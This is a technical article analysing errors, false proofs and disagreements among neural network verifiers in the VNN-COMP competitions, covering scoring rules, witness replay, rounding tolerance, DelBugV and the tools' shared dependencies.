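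| Tool | Correct verdicts | Counted as wrong | Share wrong | Where the errors fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% | safeNLP (54), MalBeWare (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
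| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% | cGAN |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% | SAT ReLU |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 0% | |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 0% | |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | 0% | |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | 0% | |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | 0% | |

Several of these tools are new. Agate is an early implementation by a single unaffiliated developer, and Bright, from the University of Kent, is still under development. SuperSimple, from RWTH Aachen, is a deliberately minimal baseline. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook, was built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and it finished second overall with no counted errors.

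Without Agate, 180 of about 24,300 verdicts (0.7%) were wrong. NeuralSAT and nnenum made 140 of these errors on one benchmark, safeNLP, which checks whether small sentence classifiers keep their answer when someone rewords a sentence. NeuralSAT got 8% of its safeNLP verdicts and 8 of its 35 SoundnessBench verdicts wrong, but none of its other 1,647. SuperSimple got 14 of 79 wrong on SAT ReLU and none of 1,486 elsewhere.

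The errors cluster by benchmark, which suggests that particular kinds of query trigger bugs. If each tool had a small constant chance of failing, its errors would instead be spread over the benchmarks roughly in proportion to their size. Because of this clustering, a tool's average error rate is a poor guide to how it will do on a new network. The clustering also matters for choosing a pair of tools. The totals per benchmark don't show whether NeuralSAT and nnenum returned false proofs on the same safeNLP queries. If they did, a user who cross-checked one against the other would have accepted those proofs.

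A wrong result loses as many points as fifteen correct ones earn, so the developers had good reason to avoid these errors. If NeuralSAT had returned unknown in all 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished third instead of fourth, ahead of PyRAT with 1,814. Its developers most likely did not know about the problem when they submitted.

### False proofs and bad witnesses

The organisers title their list "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. It therefore mixes false proofs with less serious errors, SAT verdicts whose counterexample was invalid or missing.

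The other tools' results sometimes reveal which kind of error occurred. If the property holds, an UNSAT verdict would have been correct, so the error must be a SAT verdict without a valid witness. If another tool has a valid witness, the error could be either a wrong UNSAT verdict or a SAT verdict without a valid witness.

Most, and perhaps all, of Agate's errors were invalid witnesses. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output made witnesses invalid. The results fit this explanation. Agate received credit for 254 proofs but no SAT verdicts, and on safeNLP, where the leading tools found witnesses for 662 queries, it had 661 errors. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used in databases and video streaming, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 queries, so Agate's one error there must be a false SAT verdict. However, the developer says only that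 the bug contributed to the poor result, so Agate may have had other faults.

SobolBox is the most likely source of proofs that are actually false. On the cGAN benchmark, which has 21 queries about image generators, it received credit for all nine queries on which the property holds and for ten of the twelve on which it fails. It got the other two wrong, and other tools returned witnesses for both. Its UNSAT verdicts are based on a search, so it probably missed these two violations.

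ACT's errors on the distribution shift benchmark are harder to interpret. The benchmark combines an image generator with a digit classifier and tests whether the classifier handles sheared images. The property holds on 64 of the 72 queries, and ACT proved all 64. It found one of the eight violations and erred on the other seven. It may have returned UNSAT for nearly everything, or it may have found the violations but written out bad witnesses.

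SAT ReLU was built to settle questions of this kind, because its proposer knows every answer in advance. Each query encodes a random logical formula as a network, with 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not. An input of exactly 0 or 1 stands for false or true. A second output of the network, $y_2$, is positive whenever any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a witness must have $y_2 \le 0$. Since the output changes continuously, $y_2$ is exactly 0 at every witness. All the witnesses therefore lie on the boundary of the violating region, where small numerical errors can do damage in both directions:

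- An input of 0.999 instead of 1 may make $y_2$ clearly positive and spoil the witness.
- A lower limit on $y_2$ that rounding pushes slightly above 0 "proves" that no witness exists.

CORA solved 99 of these 100 queries and gave a wrong answer on the other, which has a solution. SuperSimple's 14 errors could be of either kind. Four tools (alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) solved all 100.

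The same ambiguity affects the largest group of errors. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT got credit for all but 28 of the 418 queries on which the property holds, so at least 58 of its 86 errors were on queries with a known violation. On SoundnessBench, which contains violations that are hard to find, at least seven of its eight errors were too. Those 65 or more errors could be false proofs. Alpha-beta-CROWN's one error was also on SoundnessBench, which its own team proposed. It solved 59 of the 60 queries, against 53 for Vibecheck, but finished second because of the penalty.

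Of the 180 errors by the twelve tools other than Agate, three are certainly bad witnesses (the ACAS Xu results below), two are probably false proofs, and the other 175 could be either. This means at most 177 false proofs were found, compared with 12,948 proofs that received credit, so at most about 1.3% of the UNSAT verdicts were shown to be false. Readers can get a more exact figure by looking up the penalised verdicts in the result files that the organisers publish for each tool.

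### Twelve verifiers on one safety system

ACAS Xu comes closest in the competition to a deliberate cross-check of a safety-related system. Its 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Verifier developers have tested their tools on these networks for years. In 2026 every entrant attempted the benchmark, which had 186 queries with a time limit of 116 seconds each.

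Three tools, alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 queries and reported the same totals, with the property holding on 139 and failing on 47. All the tools except Agate returned about 2,010 verdicts in total, of which four (0.2%) were wrong. This rate is well below the one on safeNLP, which suggests that years of shared testing have removed most of the bugs these networks can trigger.

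ACT made three of the four errors. All three are on queries that several other tools proved, so ACT must have reported violations without a valid witness. Checking for a valid witness would reveal these errors without a second verifier.

The fourth error, by nnenum, shows how much the choice of second verifier matters. A violation exists on that query, and seven other tools found one, including Bright in 0.35 seconds, alpha-beta-CROWN in 0.47 seconds and ACT in 76 seconds. If nnenum returned a false proof here, a cross-check with any of those seven would have exposed it, but NeuralSAT, n2v, SuperSimple and SobolBox would not have helped because they returned no usable verdict. ACT solved the query even though it finished six places below NeuralSAT in the overall ranking.

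The ACAS Xu results give a better idea of what to expect from a cross-check than the 24 matching verdicts on industrial control programs do, because they come from a larger and more varied group of tools, including some new ones.

### When no rival has a witness

Verifiers already disagreed in the early rounds of VNN-COMP. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports twelve participating teams. That year's disagreements involved Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl, a collection of verification algorithms written in Julia. Five years later, nnenum still has 58 counted errors, while NNV has none.

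Counts from different years are hard to compare because the rules have changed. Before 2026, the organisers allowed a witness to miss the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory verdicts could then both count as correct, because one verifier could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to a slightly relaxed version of it.

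The most instructive case is from the 2023 round, summarised in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). One benchmark tested verifiers on vision transformers, image classifiers built on the attention mechanism that language models also use. The verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every query. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so the comparison did not contradict Marabou. Its result later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver.

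How the benchmark was made helps explain why the comparison missed this. Its proposers, the alpha-beta-CROWN team, wanted hard queries about small perturbations of photographs, with $\varepsilon = 1/255$. They removed every candidate query on which a strong attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation, and every query that a simple bound calculation could prove. The remaining 200 queries were difficult to prove and had few, if any, violations that a rival tool could find, so a faulty verifier that always answers UNSAT gets a perfect score on them.

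The proposers now warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. They built their CIFAR100 benchmark differently, keeping about 18% of queries with known violations so that a false proof could show up.

The vision transformers returned in 2026, and again one tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 queries. The next best were alpha-beta-CROWN with 123, Vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70, and no tool reported a valid violation. ACT is usually weaker. It proved 35 queries on CIFAR100, where alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127, and finished tenth overall. The transformer queries account for a quarter of its credited proofs.

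ACT may simply have a method that suits transformers, and no result in the competition contradicts any of these proofs. But the same was true of Marabou's in 2023. Up to 77 of ACT's proofs have no support from another tool, and anyone relying on one of them should treat it as unconfirmed. ACT does check its own bounds by running the network on sampled inputs and testing whether the values fall within them. In the worked network of the previous section, a faulty upper limit of 1.2 on $y$ would fail this check as soon as the tool sampled $(1, 0)$, where $y = 2$. The check can only expose bounds that a sampled point violates, so it is weakest where violations are rare.

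The transformers are an extreme example of a wider gap. On four regular benchmarks, with 484 queries in total, no tool produced a valid witness. The tools were credited with 1,681 proofs on these benchmarks, about an eighth of the track's total, and comparing their verdicts could not have shown any of those proofs to be false. Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench with this gap in mind.

### A disagreement that nobody lost

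The error count can also miss a disagreement. The extended track had 245 further queries on six benchmarks, and none of its six tools received a penalty. One benchmark has 50 queries about an adaptive cruise controller, the part of a car that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Alpha-beta-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs on it, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, alpha-beta-CROWN must have disagreed with each of the other two tools on at least one query.

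Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, verifiers received credit for opposite answers on at least one query. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that no violation exists, while the other two verifiers each reported a violation.

Under the 2026 rules, a witness that satisfies the output condition only up to a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but cannot make another tool's proof count as wrong. This is fair to the competitors, because rounding can slightly change a network's outputs. But a user who cross-checked the tools on such a query would see one report SAT and another UNSAT, and would have to decide how to interpret the conflict. A count of zero errors therefore does not mean that the tools always agreed.

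### What error rate does the record support?

Error rates taken from the table, such as 0% for PyRAT and 4% for nnenum, are too generous for false proofs, because a false proof can be detected only on a query for which some tool has a valid witness. In the regular track, about 1,180 of the 3,373 queries meet this condition, and more than half of those come from safeNLP.

Even on these queries, a tool's proof methods often don't run. NNV, for example, computes output sets only when sampling has found no violation, and it correctly reported 963 violations. Its proof methods therefore ran on at most about 220 queries where a proof would have been false, and they may have run out of time on many of those. No false proof came to light, but if one treats the 220 queries as random trials, a standard rule of thumb for zero failures (three divided by the number of trials) still allows a false-proof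 rate of up to about 1.4% at 95% confidence. The 1,028 correct proofs don't lower that bound, because a tool that returned UNSAT on every query would have got those right too.

SobolBox searches for counterexamples and returns UNSAT when it gives up, without proving anything. Yet 204 of its UNSAT verdicts were correct. Even if both of its errors were also UNSAT verdicts, its error rate on them was only about 1%. A low error count on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a tool's reasoning is sound.

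Research groups propose the benchmarks, often to show where verifiers struggle, so the queries are also not a sample of what a safety engineer would ask. Some queries are synthetic, like those in SAT ReLU, and others were left after filters removed the easy ones. SafeNLP supplies almost a third of the queries because each takes at most 20 seconds. If its proposers had selected 100 specifications instead of 1,080, the counts for NeuralSAT and nnenum would probably be far lower, even though both programs would have the same bugs.

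The competition programs also differ from what a user would install. The alpha-beta-CROWN team asks people to use its competition submission only to reproduce the results, and the main version for everything else. Agate's developer has already fixed the bug behind its bad witnesses and improved its tests. Some entrants, such as NNV's team, also adapt their tools to the benchmarks, though NeuralSAT's developers say they do no tuning. New code may make the counts worse than they would be for a settled release, and tuning to known benchmarks may make them better. The results don't show which effect is larger.

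False or unsupported verdicts are common enough to plan for. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, had at least one counted error. Several tools' errors were concentrated on particular kinds of network, so a user with such a network would have met them repeatedly. For benchmarks with known answers, the organisers plan to explore using those answers as the ground truth, which would catch a false proof even if every other tool returned unknown. They also list a more rigorous soundness evaluation as an idea for future rounds, and their longer-term goal is to require a checkable proof with each UNSAT verdict.

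## How is a disagreement between verifiers settled?

Two verifiers disagree when one returns SAT and the other returns UNSAT on the same query. Only the SAT verdict comes with a witness, an input that anyone can run through the network, so people settling the disagreement start by checking it.

### Replaying the witness

Elsaleh and Katz (2023), in *DelBugV*, describe the basic test. When two verifiers contradict each other, one of them must have returned SAT and supplied an input. If the network really violates the property on that input, the verifier that returned UNSAT is faulty. If it doesn't, the verifier that returned SAT is faulty. In practice this takes five steps:

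1. Confirm that both tools read the same network file and the same property file.
2. Check that every entry of the witness lies within the limits of the input region.
3. Run the network on the witness in a separate program, and ignore any output value that the verifier wrote next to it.
4. Compare the result with the output condition in the property file.
5. If the witness passes both checks, reject the UNSAT verdict. If it fails either one, reject the SAT verdict.

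The small network from earlier, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has a true maximum of 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. Suppose two verifiers check whether $y$ can reach 1.9. Verifier A returns UNSAT, and verifier B returns SAT with the witness $(0.98, 0.5)$. Both inputs are within bounds, and the two ReLUs output 1.48 and 0.48, so $y = 1.96$ and A's UNSAT verdict is wrong.

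Step 3 matters because verifiers sometimes get the output wrong even when the input is fine. In 2023 the competition organisers found that some tools omitted the output or gave a value that differed from the one ONNX Runtime computed. (ONNX Runtime is the standard program for executing networks stored in the ONNX format. Verifiers may also use it internally, so it isn't a fully independent check.) The organisers discarded all the stated outputs and recomputed them from the inputs, according to Brix and colleagues' report on that round.

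Step 2 can also go wrong because of rounding. Single precision cannot store 0.1 exactly, and the nearest value it can store is about 0.1000000015. If the region ends at 0.1 and a tool places its witness on that edge, a checker that uses higher precision will find the witness outside the region. A tool can avoid this by moving the witness slightly inwards before writing it out.

### What each pair of verdicts shows

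| Verifier A | Verifier B | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | SAT, valid witness | The property fails and A's proof is false. |
| UNSAT | SAT, invalid witness | B's verdict has no support. The property is still open, and only A's word supports it. |
| UNSAT | UNSAT | The tools agree, and there is no witness to test. Both may be right or both wrong. |
| UNSAT | unknown | No cross-check took place. A's proof is as good as it was before B ran. |
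| SAT | SAT | One valid witness settles the query, even if the two witnesses differ. If both are invalid, the property is open. |
| SAT | unknown | A's witness decides. If it is valid, nobody needs B's verdict. |

The second row is the easiest to misread, because rejecting the SAT verdict does not prove the UNSAT one. Suppose B had returned the witness $(0.9, 0)$ for the query about 1.9. That witness fails, because it gives $y = 1.8$. But $y = 2$ at $(1, 0)$, so B's SAT verdict is still correct and A's proof is wrong.

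Something very similar seems to have happened with Agate's spoiled witnesses on the safeNLP benchmark. A user who had cross-checked Agate against a verifier that returned a false proof would have rejected the correct verdict.

Elsaleh and Katz's test has this weakness. Once it finds the SAT verifier faulty, it treats the other verifier as the "oracle", the reference for what is correct. That is reasonable for debugging the SAT verifier, but the fault gives no evidence that the other verifier's proof is correct. It makes sense to start an attack from a failed witness before dropping it, because a valid one may lie close by. In the example, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1 is enough to make the witness valid.

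### From voting to the burden of proof

The competition did not always test witnesses. In 2020, its first year, there was little to settle because teams ran their own tools on their own hardware and the event had no winner, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023).

In 2021 the organisers ran the tools themselves but did not require a counterexample with a SAT verdict. Bak and colleagues considered two ways to handle contradictions. Under voting, they would assume that the majority was right. Under "odd-one-out", they would count a result as wrong only if a single tool differed from all the others. If two tools disagreed and no third had finished, they would ignore the query. They called both methods imperfect, since the dissenting tool might be correct. The published tables use odd-one-out,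 although the later review of the first three years describes the 2021 rule as a majority vote. The choice of method affected who took third place under one way of measuring the tools' start-up time, so the organisers awarded two third places.

A vote does not distinguish false alarms from false proofs, as the scores on Verivital, a 2021 benchmark of 60 queries about digit classifiers, show. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 53 queries and found violations on the other seven. Marabou received credit for 27 proofs and all seven violations, and its score of −2,260 implies 26 errors at 100 points each. Those errors must be SAT verdicts on queries that alpha-beta-CROWN had proved. NNV received credit for all 53 proofs and had seven errors, so it must have returned UNSAT on all 60 queries. Marabou had raised false alarms and NNV had almost certainly given false proofs, which are more dangerous, yet both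 lost 100 points per error because the other tools outnumbered them. If the rules had required witnesses, running the network 26 times would have tested Marabou's claims, and valid witnesses from any one rival would have refuted NNV's seven disputed proofs.

The organisers changed the rule the next year. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) placed the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation and introduced a standard file format for counterexamples. If tools disagree, the reported violation counts as correct exactly when its counterexample is valid. One valid counterexample therefore overrides any number of false proofs, even when a vote would have favoured them.

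In 2023 the penalty for a wrong result rose from 100 points to 150, while a correct one still earned 10. This changes when a guess pays. A tool that is right with probability $p$ gains on average only if

$$10p - 150(1 - p) > 0,$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 93.75%. With the old penalty the threshold was about 90.9%. The burden-of-proof rule and the new penalty carried over to the next round, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report.

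In 2025 the organisers found for the first time that replaying the same counterexample on different hardware could give different outputs because of rounding. A counterexample that violated the property on the verifier's machine might therefore not violate it on the judge's. Kaulen and colleagues scored the regular track twice to account for this, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by up to 0.000001.

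| Tool | Counted as wrong, no tolerance | Counted as wrong, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The more lenient test for witnesses produced eight times as many errors because each extra witness the organisers accept counts against every tool that returned UNSAT on that query. The published totals fit this exactly. Credited UNSAT verdicts fell by 433, errors rose by the same number, and credited SAT verdicts did not change for any tool. The near-miss witnesses therefore seem to have kept their points under the strict scoring as well. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

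The totals do not show how many of those 433 proofs were false. The lenient scoring was right wherever a real violation existed and rounding had invalidated the witness, but it penalised a correct proof, and the strict scoring was right, wherever the network came within a millionth of violating the property without ever doing so.

### The 2026 rule

Ladner and colleagues describe a revised check that treats inputs and outputs differently. The organisers run every witness in a fixed software environment: ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and ONNX 1.21.0 under Python 3.12, on the CPU of the machine type that the tool's developers chose. The input must satisfy the specification with no tolerance at all. The output then determines the class:

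- If the output also satisfies the specification exactly, the witness is CORRECT. The tool earns 10 points, and any tool that returned UNSAT on the query loses 150.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the witness is CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. The tool still earns 10 points, but the witness cannot count against a tool that returned UNSAT.
- Otherwise the SAT verdict is wrong and the tool loses 150 points.

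On the small network, for example, one tool in the table returns SAT with the given witness, another returns UNSAT, and no other tool has a valid witness.

| Can $y$ reach… | Witness | $y$ there | True answer | SAT tool | UNSAT tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | yes | +10 | −150 |
| 2.00005 | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | no | +10 | +10 |
| 2.001 | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | no | −150 | +10 |
| 2.00015 | $(1.0001, 0)$ | 2.0002 | no | −150 | +10 |

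In the second row, UNSAT is correct because $y$ never exceeds 2. The witness falls short of 2.00005 by 0.00005, which is within the tolerance, so both tools earn full points for contradictory answers. The same thing seems to have happened on a real benchmark in 2026, when verifiers received credit for opposite answers to the adaptive cruise control queries.

The fourth row shows why the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. The witness lies outside the box by 0.0001. A checker that allowed this error would accept the witness, since $y$ does reach 2.0002 there, and would then penalise a correct proof. The network can also amplify the input error. Here $y$ changes twice as fast as $x_1$, so an input error of 0.0001 becomes an output error of 0.0002. In a network that amplifies changes a hundredfold, it could become 0.01, whereas a tolerance on the output limits the accepted output error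 to the tolerance itself.

The rule can also let a false proof go unpenalized. Suppose the query asks whether the output can reach exactly 2, and a witness does reach it, but rounding error with these weights makes ONNX Runtime compute 1.9999999. The witness then falls into the tolerance class, and a tool that wrongly returned UNSAT keeps its points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline witnesses can still change class with the numerical details of the run, and that fixing which software is used makes the outcome reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

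Unlike a competition, which has to award points for each query, a safety engineer can refuse to count a borderline proof. The engineer can also make the query stricter by the size of the tolerance and run both tools again. For the threshold of 2.00005, the stricter query is whether $y$ can reach 1.99995. It can, so the network has no safety margin at this threshold and the disagreement no longer matters. For the earlier threshold of 2.5, the stricter query is whether $y$ can reach 2.4999, and the result is still clearly UNSAT.

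Searching for another witness can also settle the dispute. If a verifier returns a witness that barely crosses the threshold, a further search may find one that crosses it by a margin too wide for rounding to overturn. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that hold across different hardware. Searching further won't help with queries like the one in the first row of the table, where no input goes beyond the threshold and every witness lies exactly on it.

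### Which network is the dispute about?

So far the disputes have concerned tiny gaps, but rounding can also produce large ones. Suppose that the small network gets one more ReLU with a large constant, which the output layer then subtracts:

$$y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}.$$

Since $h_1 + h_2$ is never negative, $y'$ equals $y$ in exact arithmetic. Now restrict both inputs to between −0.7 and 0.7, where the true maximum is 1.4, and ask whether $y'$ can reach 1.5. The correct answer for the ideal network is UNSAT. At the input $(0.7, 0)$ both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0.7, and the result depends on how a computer does the sum:

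| Calculation at $(0.7, 0)$ | $y'$ |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 1.4 |
| Single precision, adding $h_1 + h_2$ first and the constant last | 2 |
| Single precision, starting from the constant | 0 |

Above $2^{24}$, single precision can store only every second whole number. In the second line of the table, $2^{24} + 1.4$ therefore rounds up to $2^{24} + 2$. In the third line, each addition of 0.7 is too small to change the stored value.

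If ONNX Runtime adds in the first order, the replay gives 2, which exceeds the threshold by 0.5, far more than any tolerance. The witness is judged CORRECT, and a verifier that gave a valid proof about the ideal network loses 150 points. On a machine that adds in the other order, the same witness fails. Neither verifier has a bug. They disagree because one analyzed the theoretical network and the other the deployed network, a gap that Szász and colleagues described.

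Ordinary training does not usually produce a constant of 16.8 million, so this example is extreme. But someone who wanted to hide a violation from a verifier could add such a constant. Rounding and tolerance also decide real disputes, as shown by the 433 proofs that changed status in 2025.

People settling a dispute therefore need to agree on which network they care about, and the variable types in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query can record that choice. For a deployed network, the relevant replay is on the hardware and software that will run it. A witness that works there shows a real failure, even if it does not work in exact arithmetic. An UNSAT verdict is harder to transfer to the deployed network, because the proof would have to cover every rounding error that the system can make.

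Verifiers can account for rounding, but according to Bak and colleagues this can take up to 64 times as long as ordinary single precision. Of the twelve tools in 2021, only ERAN, from ETH Zurich, was claimed to use arithmetic that was sound for floating-point numbers, and only up to the point where it called an external linear programming solver. Brix, Müller and colleagues wrote in their review that few or none of the tools submitted to the first three rounds were floating-point sound. They suggested a benchmark to expose rounding errors.

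### Shrinking a disputed query with DelBugV

Replaying a witness shows which tool is wrong but not why. The network may have thousands of neurons, and the bug may depend on only a few. Elsaleh and Katz built DelBugV to shrink the query using delta debugging, a software engineering technique that repeatedly simplifies an input that triggers a bug and keeps each simplification if the bug still appears.

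DelBugV takes a query, a faulty verifier and an oracle verifier. It removes part of the network and runs the verifiers again. It keeps the smaller network if the faulty verifier returns SAT with an invalid witness, or if both verifiers reach a verdict and still disagree. If either verifier times out or crashes, and no invalid witness has appeared, DelBugV discards the change and tries another.

The most effective simplification removes a whole layer of ReLUs. DelBugV runs the network on the witness and notes which ReLUs are active. It replaces each active one with its input and each inactive one with zero, so the layer becomes linear and can merge with the next. If $W_1, B_1$ and $W_2, B_2$ are the weights and biases of the two layers, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active ReLU and 0 for each inactive one, the merged layer has

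$$W = W_2 S W_1, \qquad B = W_2 S B_1 + B_2.$$

In the small network both ReLUs are active at $(1, 0)$, so $S$ is the identity and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The whole network is now $y = 2x_1$. If verifier A still reports that $y$ cannot reach 1.9, its developer knows that the bug has nothing to do with ReLUs.

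If removing the layer makes the bug vanish, DelBugV can merge two neurons instead. It averages their incoming weights and adjusts the outgoing weight so that the next layer receives the same value on the witness. Here that gives $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which keeps one ReLU. If only one neuron of the pair is active, DelBugV deletes the other. By default it tries to remove convolutional layers first, then fully connected layers from the output backwards, and merges neurons last.

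Elsaleh and Katz tested this on 13 disputed cases from the 2021 competition, involving Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. The networks shrank by 96.8% on average, and by at least 95% in every case. One network went from 1,306 neurons to 11, and another, which included a convolutional layer, went from 9,326 to 12. In six cases no hidden layer was left, so the two verifiers disagreed about a linear formula. A person can find the maximum of a linear formula over a box by hand, by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger result.

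The evidence is narrow, though, because 11 of the 13 cases come from the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have only 310 neurons each. Every simplification step also requires another verifier run, so a dispute that takes hours to reproduce would be slow to shrink. The shrunken network matches the original's output on the witness, at least approximately, but may differ elsewhere. At $(0, 1)$, for example, the original small network gives 1 and its shrunken version, $y = 2x_1$, gives 0. A verifier bug exposed by the shrunken query is therefore real, but the query's answer can't be used to decide whether the original property holds.

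At some step, the faulty verifier may start to answer correctly while the oracle starts to answer incorrectly. The two still disagree, so DelBugV keeps the change and goes on to isolate a bug in the oracle instead. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely, since each step changes the network only locally and is more likely to trigger the old bug than a new one. They propose using several oracles and keeping a change only if all of them give the same answer and it differs from the faulty tool's.

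Replaying the witness after every step would be a safeguard that takes less computation. DelBugV already checks the faulty verifier's witness for errors, but it does not check the oracle's or treat a valid witness from the supposedly faulty verifier as a warning. If the two verifiers have swapped roles, either the supposedly faulty one now has a valid witness or the oracle has an invalid one. One extra run of the network would reveal either, except in borderline cases where rounding decides the result.

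### Disputes with no usable witness

Sometimes the tool that reports SAT gives no witness, or an invalid one, while the other reports UNSAT. A third verifier can settle the dispute by finding a valid witness. If it also reports UNSAT, the result is a majority vote, a method the competition abandoned after 2021.

Testing the UNSAT tool on a related query with a known answer is often more informative. If A returns UNSAT when asked whether $y$ can reach 2.5, and nobody has a witness, one can ask A the same question about 1.9, where $(1, 0)$ is a known violation. If A returns UNSAT again, its verdict on 2.5 can't be trusted, even though it is correct. The alpha-beta-CROWN team found a fault of this type behind Marabou's unsound 2023 results on vision transformers. Marabou passed the last part of each query to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, and Brix and colleagues note in the 2023 report that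 Gurobi could return "Infeasible" on benchmarks where counterexamples were expected. The 2024 report repeats the note and lists the same version of Marabou's code.

Exact arithmetic can settle whether a witness that lies within the tolerance is valid. Every weight that a computer stores is an exact fraction, and addition, multiplication and ReLU turn fractions into fractions, so a program that calculates with fractions can run a ReLU network on a witness without rounding. For the query about 2.00005, the exact value of $y$ at $(1, 0)$ is 2, so the witness fails for the ideal network. Functions such as the sigmoid don't produce fractions, so for them a program has to compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on the output instead. Both calculations cover a single input, so they can rule out a witness but can't show that no other witness exists.

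Only a checkable proof, such as the multipliers that Marabou can record for each case of its search, can settle a dispute in favour of UNSAT. With both ReLUs active, the combined constraint from earlier is $2x_1 + a_1 + a_2 - y = 0$. For a threshold of 2.00005, the left side is at most −0.00005, so it cannot equal 0. If the proofs for the other cases are also valid, no violating input exists, and the SAT tool is wrong regardless of its witness.

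The checker needs exact arithmetic here too. If the threshold is 2.0000001, a single-precision checker would round it to 2, find that the left side can reach 0, and reject a correct proof. The dispute would stay open, because a rejected proof does not show that the property fails. Even an accepted proof settles the question only for the ideal network, and only if the preprocessing before the proof was correct.

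Brix, Müller and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the competition could add a category that requires or rewards a verifiable proof with each UNSAT verdict. Compulsory proofs remain a longer-term goal, and for now only a tool that reports a violation must provide evidence.

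## What do separately developed verifiers have in common?

When two verifiers both return UNSAT, there is no counterexample to replay, so the value of their agreement depends on whether one fault could have caused both verdicts. One fault can affect both because verifiers share code, solvers and mathematics, and some have the same authors.

### The parts list

The table lists the main parts of the thirteen tools that entered the 2026 competition. Its entries come from the developers' descriptions in the report by Ladner and colleagues, except the entry for NeuralSAT's bounding library, which comes from Zhou and colleagues. The alpha-beta-CROWN team maintains that library, auto_LiRPA, which computes linear bounds. PyTorch and JAX are frameworks for numerical computing on GPUs. Gurobi, GLPK and HiGHS are optimisers that solve linear programs, and Z3 is a general constraint solver.

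| Tool | How it gets its bounds | Solver | Framework | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | auto_LiRPA | Gurobi, on some benchmarks | PyTorch | University of Illinois |
| NeuralSAT | auto_LiRPA | Gurobi | PyTorch | George Mason |
| SuperSimple | auto_LiRPA | none | PyTorch | RWTH Aachen |
| Bright | own code for the CROWN methods | Gurobi | JAX | Kent |
| Vibecheck | own mix of linear bounds, zonotopes and stars | Gurobi | none named | Stony Brook |
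| nnenum | stars, zonotopes, linear bounds | GLPK, optionally Gurobi | Python with ONNX Runtime | Stony Brook |
| ACT | own abstract bounds | optionally Gurobi | PyTorch | New South Wales |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | none named | Python, closed source | CEA-List |
| CORA | zonotopes | none named | MATLAB | TU Munich |
| NNV | stars | none named | MATLAB | Vanderbilt |
| n2v | stars, zonotopes, boxes | HiGHS | PyTorch | Vanderbilt |
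| Agate | intervals | none | JAX | one developer |
| SobolBox | sampling, no bounds | Z3 | Python | IIT Gandhinagar |

Three tools get their bounds from auto_LiRPA, and six can call Gurobi, but these shared dependencies are easy to miss. The overview table in the competition report lists Gurobi for only three tools, and the entries for Bright, Vibecheck and nnenum mention it further down. NeuralSAT's entry describes an "abstraction-based theory solver" without naming auto_LiRPA. Anyone choosing a pair of verifiers therefore needs to check the tools' dependency files as well as their descriptions. Most users can't do this for PyRAT, because its source is closed.

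### One relaxation, several names

The mathematics overlaps even where the code doesn't. Take a ReLU whose input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, and let $\lambda = u/(u-l)$. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a basic zonotope and an approximate star enclose its output $h$ as follows:

| Method | Upper limit on $h$ | Lower limit on $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | $\lambda(z - l)$ | $\alpha z$, with $\alpha$ tuned between 0 and 1 |
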